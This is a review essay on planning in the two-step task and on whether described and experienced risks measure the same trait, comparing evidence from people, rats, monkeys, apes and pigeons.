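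The results suggest that "planning deficit" can cover different problems. Someone may fail to discover where the keys lead, fail to understand an explanation, or know the structure but not use it. In this study the OCD group seemed to have more trouble with discovery. A treatment that helps people use what they know would not address that problem, and a test that begins with a full explanation would not detect it.

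### Misunderstood instructions

Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue instead that many people whose choices look model-free are planning all along but misunderstand how the task works.

They came to this view by accident. As they recount in the blog post *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they had designed a two-step task to study habits and found effects of reward that neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain. They concluded that participants had misunderstood the task, so they replaced the abstract symbols and probabilities in the instructions with a story that gave a physical cause for each event. To their surprise, the evidence for model-free learning disappeared.

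Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) give early figures in a poster, also titled *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*. In their study, 45 people heard a story about either magic carpets or spaceships that explained the rare transitions. On a scale from 0 (purely model-free) to 1 (purely model-based), the median score was 0.76 with carpets and 0.79 with spaceships. The median was 0.39 among the 17 participants of the original 2011 study and 0.27 in a replication with 206 people. The gap is large, but these groups came from different studies, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the story.

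Simulations in the poster also show that a planner with a wrong model can look partly model-free. One simulated planner learns at a rate of 0.8 after a common transition but only 0.2 after a rare one, as a person might if they regarded rare transitions as accidents. With the 80/20 transitions and starting values used earlier, a coin after a common transition puts the key just pressed 0.24 ahead of the other key, while a coin after a rare transition puts it only 0.06 behind. On average, a coin therefore makes this planner more likely to repeat its first choice, which the standard analysis counts as model-free learning. A second simulated planner wrongly believes that one of the first symbols is unlucky and halves the value of whatever follows it. The analysis misclassifies this planner in the same way.

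Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues tested this explanation on their own data. They fitted models of both mistaken planners and of a third planner who believes that each key leads to only one destination at a time but that this destination changes often, so only the latest transition matters. All three models fitted the choices in sessions 1 and 3 worse than the standard models did.

They add two arguments. First, planners with muddled models still respond differently to coins after common and rare transitions. In the example above, this difference is larger than the average effect of a coin. The volunteers in session 1, however, showed a strong effect of coins and almost no difference between the two kinds of transition. Second, the effect of coins appeared from the first trials, before people had time to form an elaborate theory.

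These arguments work well against the mistaken planners that the researchers fitted, but less well against a very simple mistake. Someone who believes that the up and down keys produce coins directly, and who ignores the side circles, will choose exactly like the simplest model-free learner. Whether to call this planning with a one-step model or no planning is partly a question of definition, and choices alone can't settle it. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) make the related point in *Hierarchical Action Control* that a goal-directed action may look habitual because the person is confused or forgetful.

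Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues accept that mistaken models may explain some choices in the later sessions, and that little can be concluded about the standard task from their findings. The argument for misunderstanding is stronger in the standard task, because participants receive a complicated explanation that they can misunderstand. In an earlier version of their paper, *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners in the two-stage task*, Feher da Silva and Hare report that many participants misunderstood the task in important ways. But misunderstanding may not explain everything in the standard task either. When 59 students in Madrid heard the magic carpet story, they showed a mixture of model-based and model-free learning, and excluding those who failed questions about the rules made no meaningful difference.

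The two research teams agree that better explanations lead to more model-based choice, but they disagree about people who lack a good explanation. This matters for psychiatry because, if Feher da Silva and Hare are right, a patient group that scores low on model-based choice may have understood the instructions less well, and its score is little evidence about habits.

### Rats on the two-step task

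Rats have to learn the structure of the task by doing it. Hasz and Redish (2018), in *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats*, built a maze in which a left or right turn led to one of two second choices, with the same 80/20 split. Both second choices took place at the same junction, where sounds and patterns on screens indicated which one the rat faced. Every path ended in food after a wait that varied between 1 and 30 seconds, so a short wait served as the reward in place of a coin.

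The seven rats used a mixture of strategies. A model-based rule fitted their choices better than a model-free one, and a combination fitted better than either. On the scale from 0 to 1, the estimate for the rats was about 0.65, which is above the medians for people who had ordinary instructions (0.27 and 0.39) and below those for people who had heard a story (0.76 and 0.79). These figures do not show which species plans better, because the tasks differed in many ways and the human score changed so much with the instructions.

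Training is one of the largest differences between the rat and human experiments. After three weeks of handling and preparation, the rats trained for another 24 days. The researchers first blocked one side of each junction so that the rats sampled every path, then opened the second choice, and finally ran the full task for eight days. They began collecting data after this training, over at least 48 sessions per rat. Each rat ran between 3,313 and 4,478 laps in these sessions, whereas the human volunteers had 900 trials, all in one day, before they heard the explanation. Hasz and Redish assumed in their analysis that the rats already knew the 80/20 split when the recorded sessions began.

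This training partly replaces the explanation that people get, since it gives the animals time to learn where each turn leads. On another two-stage task, rats chose early in training as if there were only one stage, and learned the true structure later. An untrained rat and an uninstructed person may therefore start with a similar understanding of the task. Comparing a trained rat with a person in their first session would make the rat look like the better planner, but part of the difference would come from the rat's weeks of practice.

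More training can raise or lower a planning score, depending on the task. In simpler tasks, such as pressing a lever for food, rats usually begin with goal-directed actions and become more habitual with practice. The volunteers in Lisbon and New York instead shifted from model-free choice towards a little more planning. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues attribute the difference to their task's more complex structure and changing rewards, which make a model harder to learn at first and stop habits from settling on the right values.

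A third possibility is that a well-trained animal only appears to plan. Hasz and Redish warn that some model-free strategies produce choices that look model-based. For example, an animal could learn a separate habit for each place where food arrived, such as "after a quick meal on the right, turn right first". It would switch after a rare transition as a planner does, but without predicting anything. Weeks of practice give an animal plenty of time to learn such rules. The analysis can mislead even without such rules. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) show that small changes in task design can make a purely model-free learner produce the pattern researchers usually attribute to planning.

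Pike, Lowther and Robinson (2021), in *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry*, discuss another rat version of the task, by Miller and colleagues, in which the rats showed little sign of model-free learning. Miller and colleagues suggested that the rats may have differed from people because they were trained for longer. They also found that switching off the hippocampus or the orbitofrontal cortex reduced model-based choice. They compared rats with the same training, so this finding does not depend on matching rats to people.

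Pike and colleagues propose adjusting the rats' hours of training until rats and people rely on model-free learning to the same extent. This could help researchers who want to test a drug on similar behaviour in both species. But they could not then use the task to find out whether rats and people differ in how much they plan, because they would have chosen the amount of training that removes the difference.

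## Do described and experienced tasks measure the same trait in a person?

People who take many risks in one laboratory task often take few in another. The description-experience gap does not predict this, because it is a difference between group averages. To measure a personal trait, a psychologist also needs to know how people rank relative to one another. If experience made everyone choose a risky option 10 percentage points more often, the average would change but people would stay in the same order. Two formats could also produce the same average while ranking people in completely different orders.

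### Agreement and reliability

Psychologists check a test of this kind for convergent validity, the extent to which it ranks people in the same order as another test of the same trait, and for retest reliability, the extent to which it ranks them in the same order on two occasions. They usually express each as a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores line up perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

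In *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, the average sure amount that people considered as good as a gamble with unknown odds was 28.7, and nine days later it was 29.1. This steady average is not evidence of reliability, because it would be the same if half the participants had swapped scores with each other.

Noise in the scores limits how well two tests can agree:

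r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

If two tasks measure exactly the same trait but each has a reliability of 0.46, their scores will correlate at only 0.46. Researchers can estimate what the correlation would be without measurement error by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, but the estimate becomes unstable when the reliabilities are low.

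Experienced tasks have a source of noise that described tasks lack. If someone takes a test twice and each time draws seven outcomes from the gamble with a 0.1 chance of 32, there is about a 50% chance that they see the prize in only one of the two tests. Their choice may then change even though their attitude to risk has not.

### How well risk measures agree

In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Twenty-two were questionnaire scores for attitudes, such as how willing people were to take risks in general. Eight measured how often people engaged in real activities, such as smoking and gambling. The other nine came from behavioural tasks, most of which paid money. These included choices between described gambles, the sampling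 procedure, and a balloon task in which each pump earns money but may burst the balloon and lose the money earned on it.

The behavioural tasks barely correlated with one another, averaging 0.08, compared with 0.20 among the attitude scores. When the researchers ranked everyone on each task and averaged each person's ranks, the results looked almost like those from random rankings. The tasks' average correlations were only 0.06 with attitudes and 0.03 with real activities.

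The researchers then looked for a general factor, a single score that captures what many measures have in common. They found one, but it mostly reflected attitudes and real activities, and it explained little or none of the variation in the behavioural tasks. Among the 109 people who repeated the measures six months later, this factor had a retest correlation of 0.85, while the behavioural tasks averaged 0.46.

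People report both their own attitudes and their own activities, so someone who likes to seem daring could exaggerate both. Frey and colleagues doubt that this explains the agreement between the two reports. They cite research on impulsivity in which the judgements of people who knew the participants correlated at about 0.5 with questionnaires and about 0.1 with behavioural tasks. They also suggest that people answer questionnaires by recalling episodes from their own lives. If so, a verbal question may draw on more experience of risk than an hour of behavioural tasks provides.

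A much larger review by Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, covered 358 measures and 579,114 people from 33 long-running surveys. Reliability was even lower for behavioural tasks, a category that combines lotteries with tasks like the balloon task. The table compares the two studies. "Agreement" means the average correlation between measures of the same kind.

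| Kind of measure | Agreement, Frey and colleagues | Reliability, Frey and colleagues | Agreement, Bagaïni and colleagues | Reliability, Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Real activities | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The two studies differ on how much of the disagreement between tasks could be noise. After the correction, the averages from Frey and colleagues give a true correlation between tasks of about 0.08 / 0.46 = 0.17, which suggests the tasks mostly measure different things. The averages from Bagaïni and colleagues give 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8, which suggests the tasks measure nearly the same thing, but with a lot of noise. These are rough calculations from averages over different sets of tasks. The 0.8 may be too high, because the behavioural measures in the surveys all concerned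 money, and a person's mood or misunderstanding on one day could affect several of them at once.

Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that noise is the main problem. They found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed, so more reliable pairs did not agree much better than less reliable ones. But this doesn't show how well two error-free tasks would agree.

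Noise explains the gap between tasks and questionnaires less well. Bagaïni and colleagues put the average correlation between different kinds of measure at about 0.1 or less. Correcting for noise would raise a correlation of 0.1 between attitudes and behavioural tasks to only about 0.26. Frey and colleagues also found the gap remained after they corrected their correlations.

### Two traits, one trait or none

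Low agreement between described and experienced tasks could have three explanations. People may have two stable traits, one for stated risks and one for risks they learn about. They may have a single trait that both kinds of task measure with a lot of noise. Or they may have no ready-made preference and work one out from whatever the task shows them, including its wording and layout. Psychologists call this last idea constructed preference. The explanations make different predictions:

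| Explanation | Different tasks, same format | Different formats | After correction for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two traits | Agree | Disagree | Formats still disagree |
| One noisy trait | Agree as far as noise allows | Agree as far as noise allows | All tasks agree closely |
| Constructed preferences | Disagree if wording or layout differs | Disagree | Disagreement remains |

One result from Frey and colleagues seems to be evidence for two traits, but it has other possible explanations. The only factor that several behavioural tasks shared came from choices between lotteries with described risks. This factor was much less stable over six months than the general factor, so they suggest it may reflect a temporary state. People who were better with numbers also took slightly more risks in these lotteries. Since the lotteries look alike, constructed preferences could also produce this factor.

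Frey and colleagues consider constructed preferences a plausible reason for the weak agreement between tasks. They also suggest that the prizes may have been too small for people to take the tasks seriously, but point out that questionnaires agree with one another even though people aren't paid for their answers.

Rosenbaum (2017), in *The Influences of Information Acquisition and Heightened Arousal on Adolescent Risk Taking*, gave young adults problems in both formats and found that the gap between their scores in the two formats varied from person to person. If this variation is real, the two formats cannot rank everyone in the same order. But both scores are noisy, so some of the variation would appear even if everyone had the same underlying gap.

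Ordinary studies rarely separate the three explanations, because their described and experienced tasks differ in more than format. *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity*, for example, used ten choices in the described task and three rounds of 50 in the experienced one. A low correlation between two such scores could come from the format, the feedback or the number of choices. A better test would give the same people several tasks in each format, with the same choice problems, and repeat them some months later. If the two formats measure different traits, people's rankings should be consistent within each format but differ between formats.

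### Culture and format

Anllo, Bavard and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries*, gave the same 561 people a learning task and a set of described lotteries. The participants came from countries including Chile, China, India, Israel, Morocco and the United States.

In the learning task, people chose between symbols in fixed pairs. The prize was 10 points in some pairs and 1 point in others. One symbol in each pair gave the prize 75% of the time and the other 25%, and people saw both outcomes after every choice. The researchers then rearranged the symbols into new pairs and stopped showing the outcomes.

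One new pair combined a symbol that had a 25% chance of 10 points with one that had a 75% chance of 1 point. The first is worth more on average (2.5 points versus 0.75), but people chose it only 33% of the time. It had been the worse symbol in its original pair, while the other had been the better one in its pair. People had apparently learned how good each symbol was relative to its original partner, which the researchers call context dependence. When the same people read the odds and prizes, they chose the 25% chance of 10 points about 60% of the time.

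The preference for the worse symbol appeared in every country, with no reliable differences between countries, but risk aversion in the described lotteries varied. The researchers measured risk aversion with a factor ν, between 0 and 1, that reduces the value of a 10-point prize to 10ν. The median ν was 0.28 in Chile and 0.62 in Israel. At the Chilean median, a 25% chance of 10 points is worth 0.25 × 2.8 = 0.7 points, less than a sure 1 point. At the Israeli median, it is worth 1.55 points, so the person should gamble.

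The study's learning task measures context dependence rather than risk preference, and none of the learned symbols offered a sure amount. The study therefore does not establish that culture shapes how people respond to described risks but not to experienced ones. A direct test would have people in each country learn about a sure 1 point and a 25% chance of 10 points from experience, then choose between them.

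For the same reason, the study is weak evidence that people have two separate risk traits. The researchers also fitted a ν to the learning task, and its correlation with the ν from the lotteries was only 0.08. But ν reflects risk aversion in the lotteries, while in the learning task it reflects how people value a prize relative to the others on offer.

In *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*, an earlier version of the paper, Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2023) considered whether people had simply underweighted the 25% chance. They argued that this would require a much larger distortion of probability than earlier research had found. Underweighting also would not explain why people learned equally well with prizes of 10 points and 1 point.

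The source of the national differences is also uncertain. Each country's sample had only about 50 people, mostly young and university-educated, who may not represent the whole population. Participants' individual characteristics, such as social status and religiosity, did not reliably predict risk aversion. Indexes of development and cultural distance between countries did, but only weakly. Even so, a cross-cultural researcher who used only described lotteries would find differences between these countries that might not exist in choices people learn from outcomes.

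### Age and the risks people learn about

Age differences in risk-taking also depend on the task, partly because people who learn quickly do better in experienced tasks. Mata, Josef and colleagues (2011), in *Age differences in risky choice*, combined 29 comparisons of younger and older adults. They found no overall difference in risk-taking on described tasks, although older adults took more risks in one of the three kinds.

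In experienced tasks, older adults could look either bold or cautious. The Iowa Gambling Task includes decks of cards that seem attractive at first but lose money on average. Older adults took more risks than younger ones in this task, by 0.28 standard deviations, because they were slower to learn to avoid these decks. In the balloon task, where people earn more if they learn to keep pumping, older adults took fewer risks, by 0.38 standard deviations. Slow learning could produce both results without any change in attitude to risk, though only two studies used the balloon task.

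The choice of format matters in practice for adolescents because, as Rosenbaum notes, programmes to reduce risk-taking usually describe what could go wrong. The best-known American example, Drug Abuse Resistance Education (D.A.R.E.), operated in 75% of school districts, but several large studies found that it did little or nothing to prevent drug use. Some classroom programmes about sexual risk have had better results.

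Teenagers may learn about many risks by taking them. A young driver who speeds usually arrives sooner and rarely gets a ticket or has an accident. After dozens of uneventful trips, the driver may treat speeding as safe, even if they could repeat the warnings from driving class. A test that states the odds of an accident would measure how the driver responds to those odds, which might not predict how they drive.

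The laboratory evidence for this idea is mixed. Rosenbaum reviewed earlier studies and found that adolescents were more likely to take greater risks than adults when the task was experienced rather than described. But when she compared adolescents and adults directly, the two groups took similar risks in both formats. However, the adolescents' choices from descriptions did not follow prospect theory as the adults' did, and there was some evidence that they neglected rare outcomes more than adults after experience.

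The failure of D.A.R.E. also doesn't prove that its format was at fault, since friends and access to drugs affect drug use too. An experienced task may not predict real behaviour any better than a described one. Frey and colleagues used behavioural tasks of both formats, and the tasks' average correlation with real risky activities was only 0.03. Their youngest participants were 20, so the figure may differ for teenagers. A psychologist who wants to predict which teenagers will speed would need to check either kind of test against how they actually drive.

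## Do animals and people really differ in their taste for risk?

In 2005, McCoy and Platt gave two rhesus monkeys a choice between a medium squirt of cherry juice and a gamble with an even chance of a large or a small squirt. Both options gave the same amount of juice on average, but the monkeys reliably preferred the gamble. They kept gambling even when the chance of a large squirt fell to one in three, which meant they got less juice. People who read the odds of a gamble usually prefer the sure gain.

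The monkeys had learned the odds from months of rewarded choices, whereas the people had read them, so the difference in their choices may not be a difference between species. Heilbronner and Hayden (2013), in *Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys*, argue that these monkeys are not inherently risk-seeking. They think three features of the usual experiments encourage gambling: very small rewards, many choices in quick succession, and odds learned from experience.

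Learning from experience can't fully explain why monkeys and people differ in their taste for risk. All animals learn this way, yet most were risk-averse when gambling for food in Kacelnik and Bateson's 1996 review of 59 studies. Experience may explain part of the difference, while the rest comes from other features of the experiments or from the species themselves.

### Why monkeys cannot simply be told the odds

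Experimenters can show a monkey a picture of the odds, such as a bar that is 80% blue for a 0.8 chance of juice. A person can understand the bar from one sentence of explanation, but a monkey has to choose bars repeatedly to learn that bluer ones give juice more often.

Experimenters also often withhold outcomes from people who read the odds, but they can't do this with monkeys, which stop taking part if they get no reward. The monkeys see an outcome after every choice, so they can keep learning. Garcia and colleagues conclude that monkeys can't be studied using description alone. The nearest equivalent for people is a description followed by feedback, and the feedback weakens the pattern that prospect theory predicts.

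Learning a symbol is still different from learning purely by experience. A monkey that knows the bars for 20%, 50% and 80% can reasonably guess the odds for a bar that is 65% blue before ever choosing it. If the options are arbitrary pictures, the monkey has to learn the odds of each new picture from scratch.

### What the monkey studies found

Garcia and colleagues listed experiments on risk preference in rhesus monkeys. The table counts their entries for gains.

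| How the monkeys learned the odds | Preferred the gamble | Preferred the safe option | No preference listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From outcomes alone | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| From symbols and outcomes | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The 11 studies in the first row are not fully independent. Seven list Platt or Hayden as an author, including the 2013 article by Heilbronner and Hayden, which mostly redraws earlier results. The sample sizes in the other six add up to 23 monkeys, but by the article's count these were only eight different animals. The remaining four studies came from other research groups and tested 13 monkeys. About 20 animals with the same preference is good evidence that rhesus monkeys gamble under these conditions, though weaker than 11 independent studies would provide.

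Garcia and colleagues call the results with symbols mixed. Most of the monkeys in those experiments still gambled, so symbols did not make them as cautious as descriptions usually make people. In one of the two exceptions, an experiment by Yamada and colleagues, the monkeys were only mildly risk-averse according to *Risky business* (Xu and Kralik, 2014), and the difference from risk neutrality was not statistically significant.

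The results for probability weighting varied more. In four of the seven entries that report it, monkeys overweighted small probabilities, as people do when they read the odds. In two they underweighted them, and in one they did neither. Two of the conflicting entries come from one study by Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues, in which the direction of the weighting depended on whether monkeys faced the same gamble repeatedly or a random mix of gambles. Only one study, by Nioche and colleagues, found all the main features of prospect theory in monkeys.

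One entry in Garcia and colleagues' list seems to be wrong. They include Eisenreich, Hayden and Zimmermann (2019) among the studies with symbols and record a preference for risk with both gains and losses, but the paper's title is *Macaques are risk-averse in a freely moving foraging task*.

In the foraging task, three monkeys moved freely around a cage about three metres wide, with a juice feeder in each corner. Two feeders were safe, giving 2 ml of juice on the first lever press and slightly less on each later press. The two risky feeders followed the same schedule but randomly added or subtracted 1 ml. The monkeys stayed longer at the safe feeders, despite a small incentive to stay longer at the risky ones. A feeder can't give less than nothing, so the risky feeders gave more on average once the scheduled amount fell below 1 ml. On the twelfth press, for example, a safe feeder gave 0.625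 ml, while a risky one gave either 1.625 ml or nothing, an average of about 0.81 ml.

The entry may refer to a second task, which two of these monkeys had done for brain recordings. In that task, they chose between coloured bars showing the size and probability of a juice reward, and they were risk-seeking. Neither task took juice away from the monkeys, so the entry for losses is puzzling too.

The foraging task belongs in the first row of the table because no symbol showed the random change in juice, so the monkeys had to learn about it from the feeders. It would be the only study of the 12 in that row to find risk aversion. Its result also counts against the idea that experience makes monkeys seek risk, because the same two animals gambled when symbols showed the odds and were cautious when they had to learn them.

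But the tasks also differed in reward size and pace. The first press at a feeder gave roughly ten times as much juice as a typical reward in the bar task, where a new choice came about every three seconds. Abundance also mattered, since the monkeys no longer preferred the safe feeders when Eisenreich and colleagues doubled the juice at every feeder but kept the random change at 1 ml.

### Symbols and experience within one species

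Researchers can separate the effect of format from that of species by giving the same animals both formats. Heilbronner and Hayden (2016) did this with rhesus monkeys in *The description-experience gap in risky choice in nonhuman primates*. Partly filled bars showed the odds of some gambles. Nature pictures stood for others, and the monkeys had learned those odds from previous choices. The monkeys took more risks with the pictures at chances of winning between 20% and 80%, so rare events can't be the only cause. People shift in the same direction with even-chance gains, as in the doors experiment. Heilbronner and Hayden concluded that the gap does not depend on language or any other uniquely human ability.

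The monkeys gambled less with the bars but were still risk-seeking, without the caution usual in humans. The size of the gap at each probability is also uncertain. Elston, Mackenzie and Mittelstädt (2021), in *Outcome uncertainty influences probability perception and risk attitudes*, object that the analysis pooled choices across probabilities and types of option, including sure rewards. They would have preferred to compare a bar directly with a picture that had the same odds.

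They made this comparison by putting people in much the same position as the monkeys. Students in Tübingen saw bars that were 20%, 50% or 80% full, but no one told them that the filled part showed the probability of winning or losing a point. Emojis replaced the nature pictures. In the first experiment, 60 students made 768 choices each and saw the outcome every time. Half of them could only win points, and the other half could only lose them.

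The students preferred an emoji to a bar with the same chance of winning, but preferred the bar when the two had the same chance of losing. The preference was strongest at 50%. A second experiment with 60 new students gave a similar result.

When they could win, the students preferred the 20% emoji to the 20% bar, as the monkeys did. People tend to overweight small probabilities that they read, so the students should have preferred the bar if it had worked like stated odds. An unexplained bar therefore seems to be a poor substitute for a description, even for people. But no group of students was told what the bars meant, so the experiment does not show how much an explanation would have changed their choices.

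It also reveals little about risk preference in the usual sense. A bar and an emoji with the same odds have the same expected value and the same variance, so neither is safer. Elston and colleagues suggest that the emojis seemed riskier because students felt less certain about their outcomes. The students learned the bars more easily, which fits this explanation.

Apes have shown a gap in the opposite direction. In *Rationality and cognitive bias in captive gorillas’ and orang-utans’ economic decision-making*, Lacombe, Brocard and colleagues (2022) tested three gorillas and five orang-utans at Basel Zoo. In both experiments, a safe cup always contained two pieces of food. In the first, the alternative was a single risky cup that only sometimes contained food, so the apes had to learn the odds and the amount from earlier trials. In the second, the apes saw the larger reward before an experimenter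 hid it under one of up to four risky cups, so they could judge the odds from the number of risky cups.

The apes chose the risky option in 39% of trials when they had to learn the odds and in 78% when they could see the odds from the number of cups. When the safe and risky options had the same expected value, gorillas showed no clear preference in the first experiment, while orang-utans became cautious in later sessions. In the second experiment, the apes chose a risky cup about 75% of the time for vegetables and 81% for grapes.

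The 78% may partly reflect how the experiment counted choices. An ape that picked a cup at random would choose a risky one 67% of the time with two risky cups, 75% with three and 80% with four, or 74% on average. The apes weren't choosing entirely at random, because they took the risky option more often when its odds or its reward improved. But gorillas tended to choose cups on the left and orang-utans those in the middle, so position influenced some choices. Showing the large reward before each trial could also have made it more tempting.

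These problems make it hard to tell whether showing the odds made the apes bolder. The study does show how much the design matters, since the same orang-utans seemed cautious in the first experiment and risk-seeking in the second.

### Animals and people in the same experiment

Another way to compare species is to have people learn as animals do. In *Reward context determines risky choice in pigeons and humans*, Ludvig, Madan and colleagues (2014) adapted the doors experiment for six pigeons and ran a matching version with 27 students. The pigeons walked into one side of a small arena to reach cups of food, and the students clicked on doors to earn points. Both groups learned all the outcomes from experience.

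| | Safe option | Risky option, equal chances |
|---|---|---|
| Pigeons, low value | 1 cup | 0 or 2 cups |
| Pigeons, high value | 3 cups | 2 or 4 cups |
| People, low value | 20 points | 0 or 40 points |
| People, high value | 60 points | 40 or 80 points |

By the end of training, both species avoided risk when the values were low and leaned towards it when they were high. Each species chose the risky option about 35 percentage points more often at high values. Ludvig and colleagues attribute this to the best and worst outcomes in the whole experiment, which seem to influence choices more than the outcomes in between. The low-value gamble could produce the worst outcome (nothing), and the high-value gamble could produce the best.

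The exact match between the species is partly luck. The 95% intervals, calculated from the test statistics, run from about 17 to 53 points for the pigeons and from 20 to 50 for the students, so a sizeable difference could have gone undetected. But the shift was clear in both species. If a researcher had tested pigeons at high values and people at low values, the pigeons would have seemed to seek risk and the people to avoid it, even though both had learned from experience.

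The study also tested an idea from foraging research that risk matters more when it is large relative to the average reward. The standard deviation was as large as the mean at low values but only a third of the mean at high values, so subjects should move further from a 50% gambling rate, in either direction, at low values. Neither species reliably did so, although six pigeons are too few to rule out the effect.

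This experiment shows that people and pigeons can behave similarly when the procedures match. It does not measure how much reading the odds would have changed the students' choices, because no group read them.

Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys*, compared two rhesus monkeys with 126 people. They based their choice problems on the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that a preference between two options stay the same when both are mixed with the same third option. For example, suppose a monkey prefers a sure 0.25 ml of water to a gamble on 0.5 ml. If the monkey then has only a one-in-four chance of receiving the option it chooses, and otherwise gets nothing, it should still prefer the first.

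The researchers fitted a statistical model to one species' choices and used it to predict the other's. Predictions from the model of people's choices correlated at 0.81 and 0.83 with the choices of the two monkeys. In the other direction, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.69. Some correlation is expected even if the species' tastes for risk differ, because any subject that understands the task will choose a gamble more often when its chance of the best outcome rises. The correlation could even be perfect if one species chose every gamble 20 percentage points more often than the other.

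Violations of the axiom followed different patterns in the two species. To explain the difference, Seak and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the choices. The parameter that bends the probability weighting curve did not differ reliably between the species, but the exponent of the value function did. People's value function was more strongly curved, which makes a sure medium reward more attractive relative to a gamble on a large one.

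With an exponent of 0.5, for instance, a sure reward half the size of the largest one is worth 71% as much, so a person who used true probabilities would need a 71% chance of the largest reward to give up the sure one. With an exponent of 2, the sure reward is worth only 25% as much, so a 25% chance would be enough.

Seak and colleagues say they used exactly the same design for both species, but they taught the task differently. People saw pie charts with numbers, faced each problem once, and were paid at the end for one randomly selected choice. The monkeys saw bars they had learned to read and received water one second after every choice. One monkey made about 31,000 choices and the other about 11,500. The stakes were also much larger for people, who could win up to $20, than for the monkeys, who received a few drops of water.

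The difference in the value function could therefore reflect the species, the feedback, the stakes or some combination of these. The very small p-value for the exponent (about 2 × 10⁻¹³) can't tell us which, because the analysis compared many sessions from only two monkeys with results from 126 people. Some people also had value functions like those of the monkeys.

An older experiment casts doubt on value functions as an explanation for the monkeys' gambling. Heilbronner and Hayden (2013) recount that researchers offered macaques a random gamble on a large or small squirt of juice, and a second option that alternated between the same two squirts. An animal that gambles only because it values large squirts disproportionately should like the two options equally. The monkeys strongly preferred the random option to the alternating one, and only weakly preferred the alternating one to a fixed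 medium squirt. Most of the gamble's appeal seems to have come from its uncertainty.

### Small stakes, fast choices and months of training

Laboratory monkeys usually gamble for 0.1 to 0.3 ml of fluid at a time. Heilbronner and Hayden estimate a monkey's daily intake at about 2,000 times this amount. For an American who earns $120 a day, the equivalent stake would be 6 cents. People are less risk-averse when stakes are this low, which economists call the peanuts effect. Many would rather have a 10% chance of $1 than a sure 10 cents.

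But low stakes don't make people risk-seeking in every task. In the 2004 experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, most students who read the odds took a sure 6 cents over a gamble on 8 cents, while most who learned from experience gambled. The stakes were the same for both groups, so the way the students learned made a large difference in this problem.

The time between choices may affect risk-taking more than the size of the rewards does. In a study by Hayden and Platt, two macaques gambled less as this time increased, and became risk-neutral when it reached 90 seconds. The macaques learned the odds from experience at every delay, so the teaching method can't explain the change.

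Heilbronner and Hayden suggest that monkeys focus on how soon the next large reward will come. An even-chance gamble produces a large reward after two tries on average. That takes about six seconds at three seconds per choice but three minutes at 90 seconds per choice, and a delayed reward is less attractive. Longer waits could also help explain why other animals look more cautious than monkeys. In one study they discuss, rats waited 146 seconds between trials and made at most 41 choices a day, whereas monkeys often make hundreds or thousands.

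Xu and Kralik changed several of these conditions at once. Their two monkeys chose between covered compartments of food, with about 15 seconds between choices and usually 64 trials a day. In the first experiment, one compartment always held one mini marshmallow, and the other was equally likely to hold two or none. The monkeys took the gamble 87% and 83% of the time. With mini M&Ms, which they liked better, the rates were 87% and 70%.

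The monkeys kept gambling in six experiments where both options had the same expected value, including one with a one-in-eight chance of eight M&Ms. In a seventh, the gamble was worth only a quarter as much as the safe option, and both monkeys switched to the safe one, so they were not just choosing the largest possible prize regardless of its odds. The results show that risk-seeking does not require juice or the very fastest pace. But a marshmallow is still a small stake, 15 seconds is much shorter than 90, and the monkeys still learned from experience.

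The difference between juice and money does not explain much of the monkeys' behaviour either. Farashahi and colleagues gave monkeys tokens that they later exchanged for juice, so the researchers could also impose losses by taking tokens away. According to Garcia and colleagues, the monkeys were about as risk-seeking with tokens as with juice. Tokens are an imperfect match for money, though, because the monkeys exchanged them almost immediately.

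People's taste for risk seems to depend on the type of reward. Rosati and Hare (2016) had people learn about payoffs from experience and found that they took more risks for food and prizes than for money. Since the participants learned in the same way for each reward, comparing animals working for food with people working for money probably exaggerates the difference between species.

In *Gambling for Gatorade*, Hayden and Platt (2008) came closest to giving people the monkeys' task. Participants gambled for sips of a sports drink and had many trials to learn the outcomes. According to Ludvig and colleagues, the participants were not consistently risk-averse. They tended to repeat a choice after a win and switch after a loss, much as monkeys do. This is evidence that the usual human caution depends on the experiment, but it does not isolate the effect of learning from experience because the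 researchers changed several conditions together.

Hunger or thirst could be another cause, since experimenters often restrict animals' food or water before a test. Levy, Thavikulwat and Glimcher (2013), in *State Dependent Valuation*, found that deprivation made people more tolerant of risk with money, on average. Van Swieten (2023), in *Gambling on an empty stomach*, reports that hunger changed people's preferences for learned risks but not for described ones. If that result holds, hunger could widen the gap between the two formats. It can't fully explain why rhesus monkeys gamble, though, because Xu and Kralik's animals had free access to food and water throughout the study.

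The effect of training is harder to judge. People usually need a few minutes of instruction, while monkeys often train for months, longer than the experiment lasts. Garcia and colleagues suggest that the monkeys' choices may become automatic, and that simplified training tasks could teach them a preference for risk before testing begins. But McCoy and Platt's monkeys kept gambling after months of practice, and Xu and Kralik saw strong preferences within a few hundred trials of each new problem. Risk-seeking probably does not require long training, though none of these studies compared monkeys with different amounts of it.

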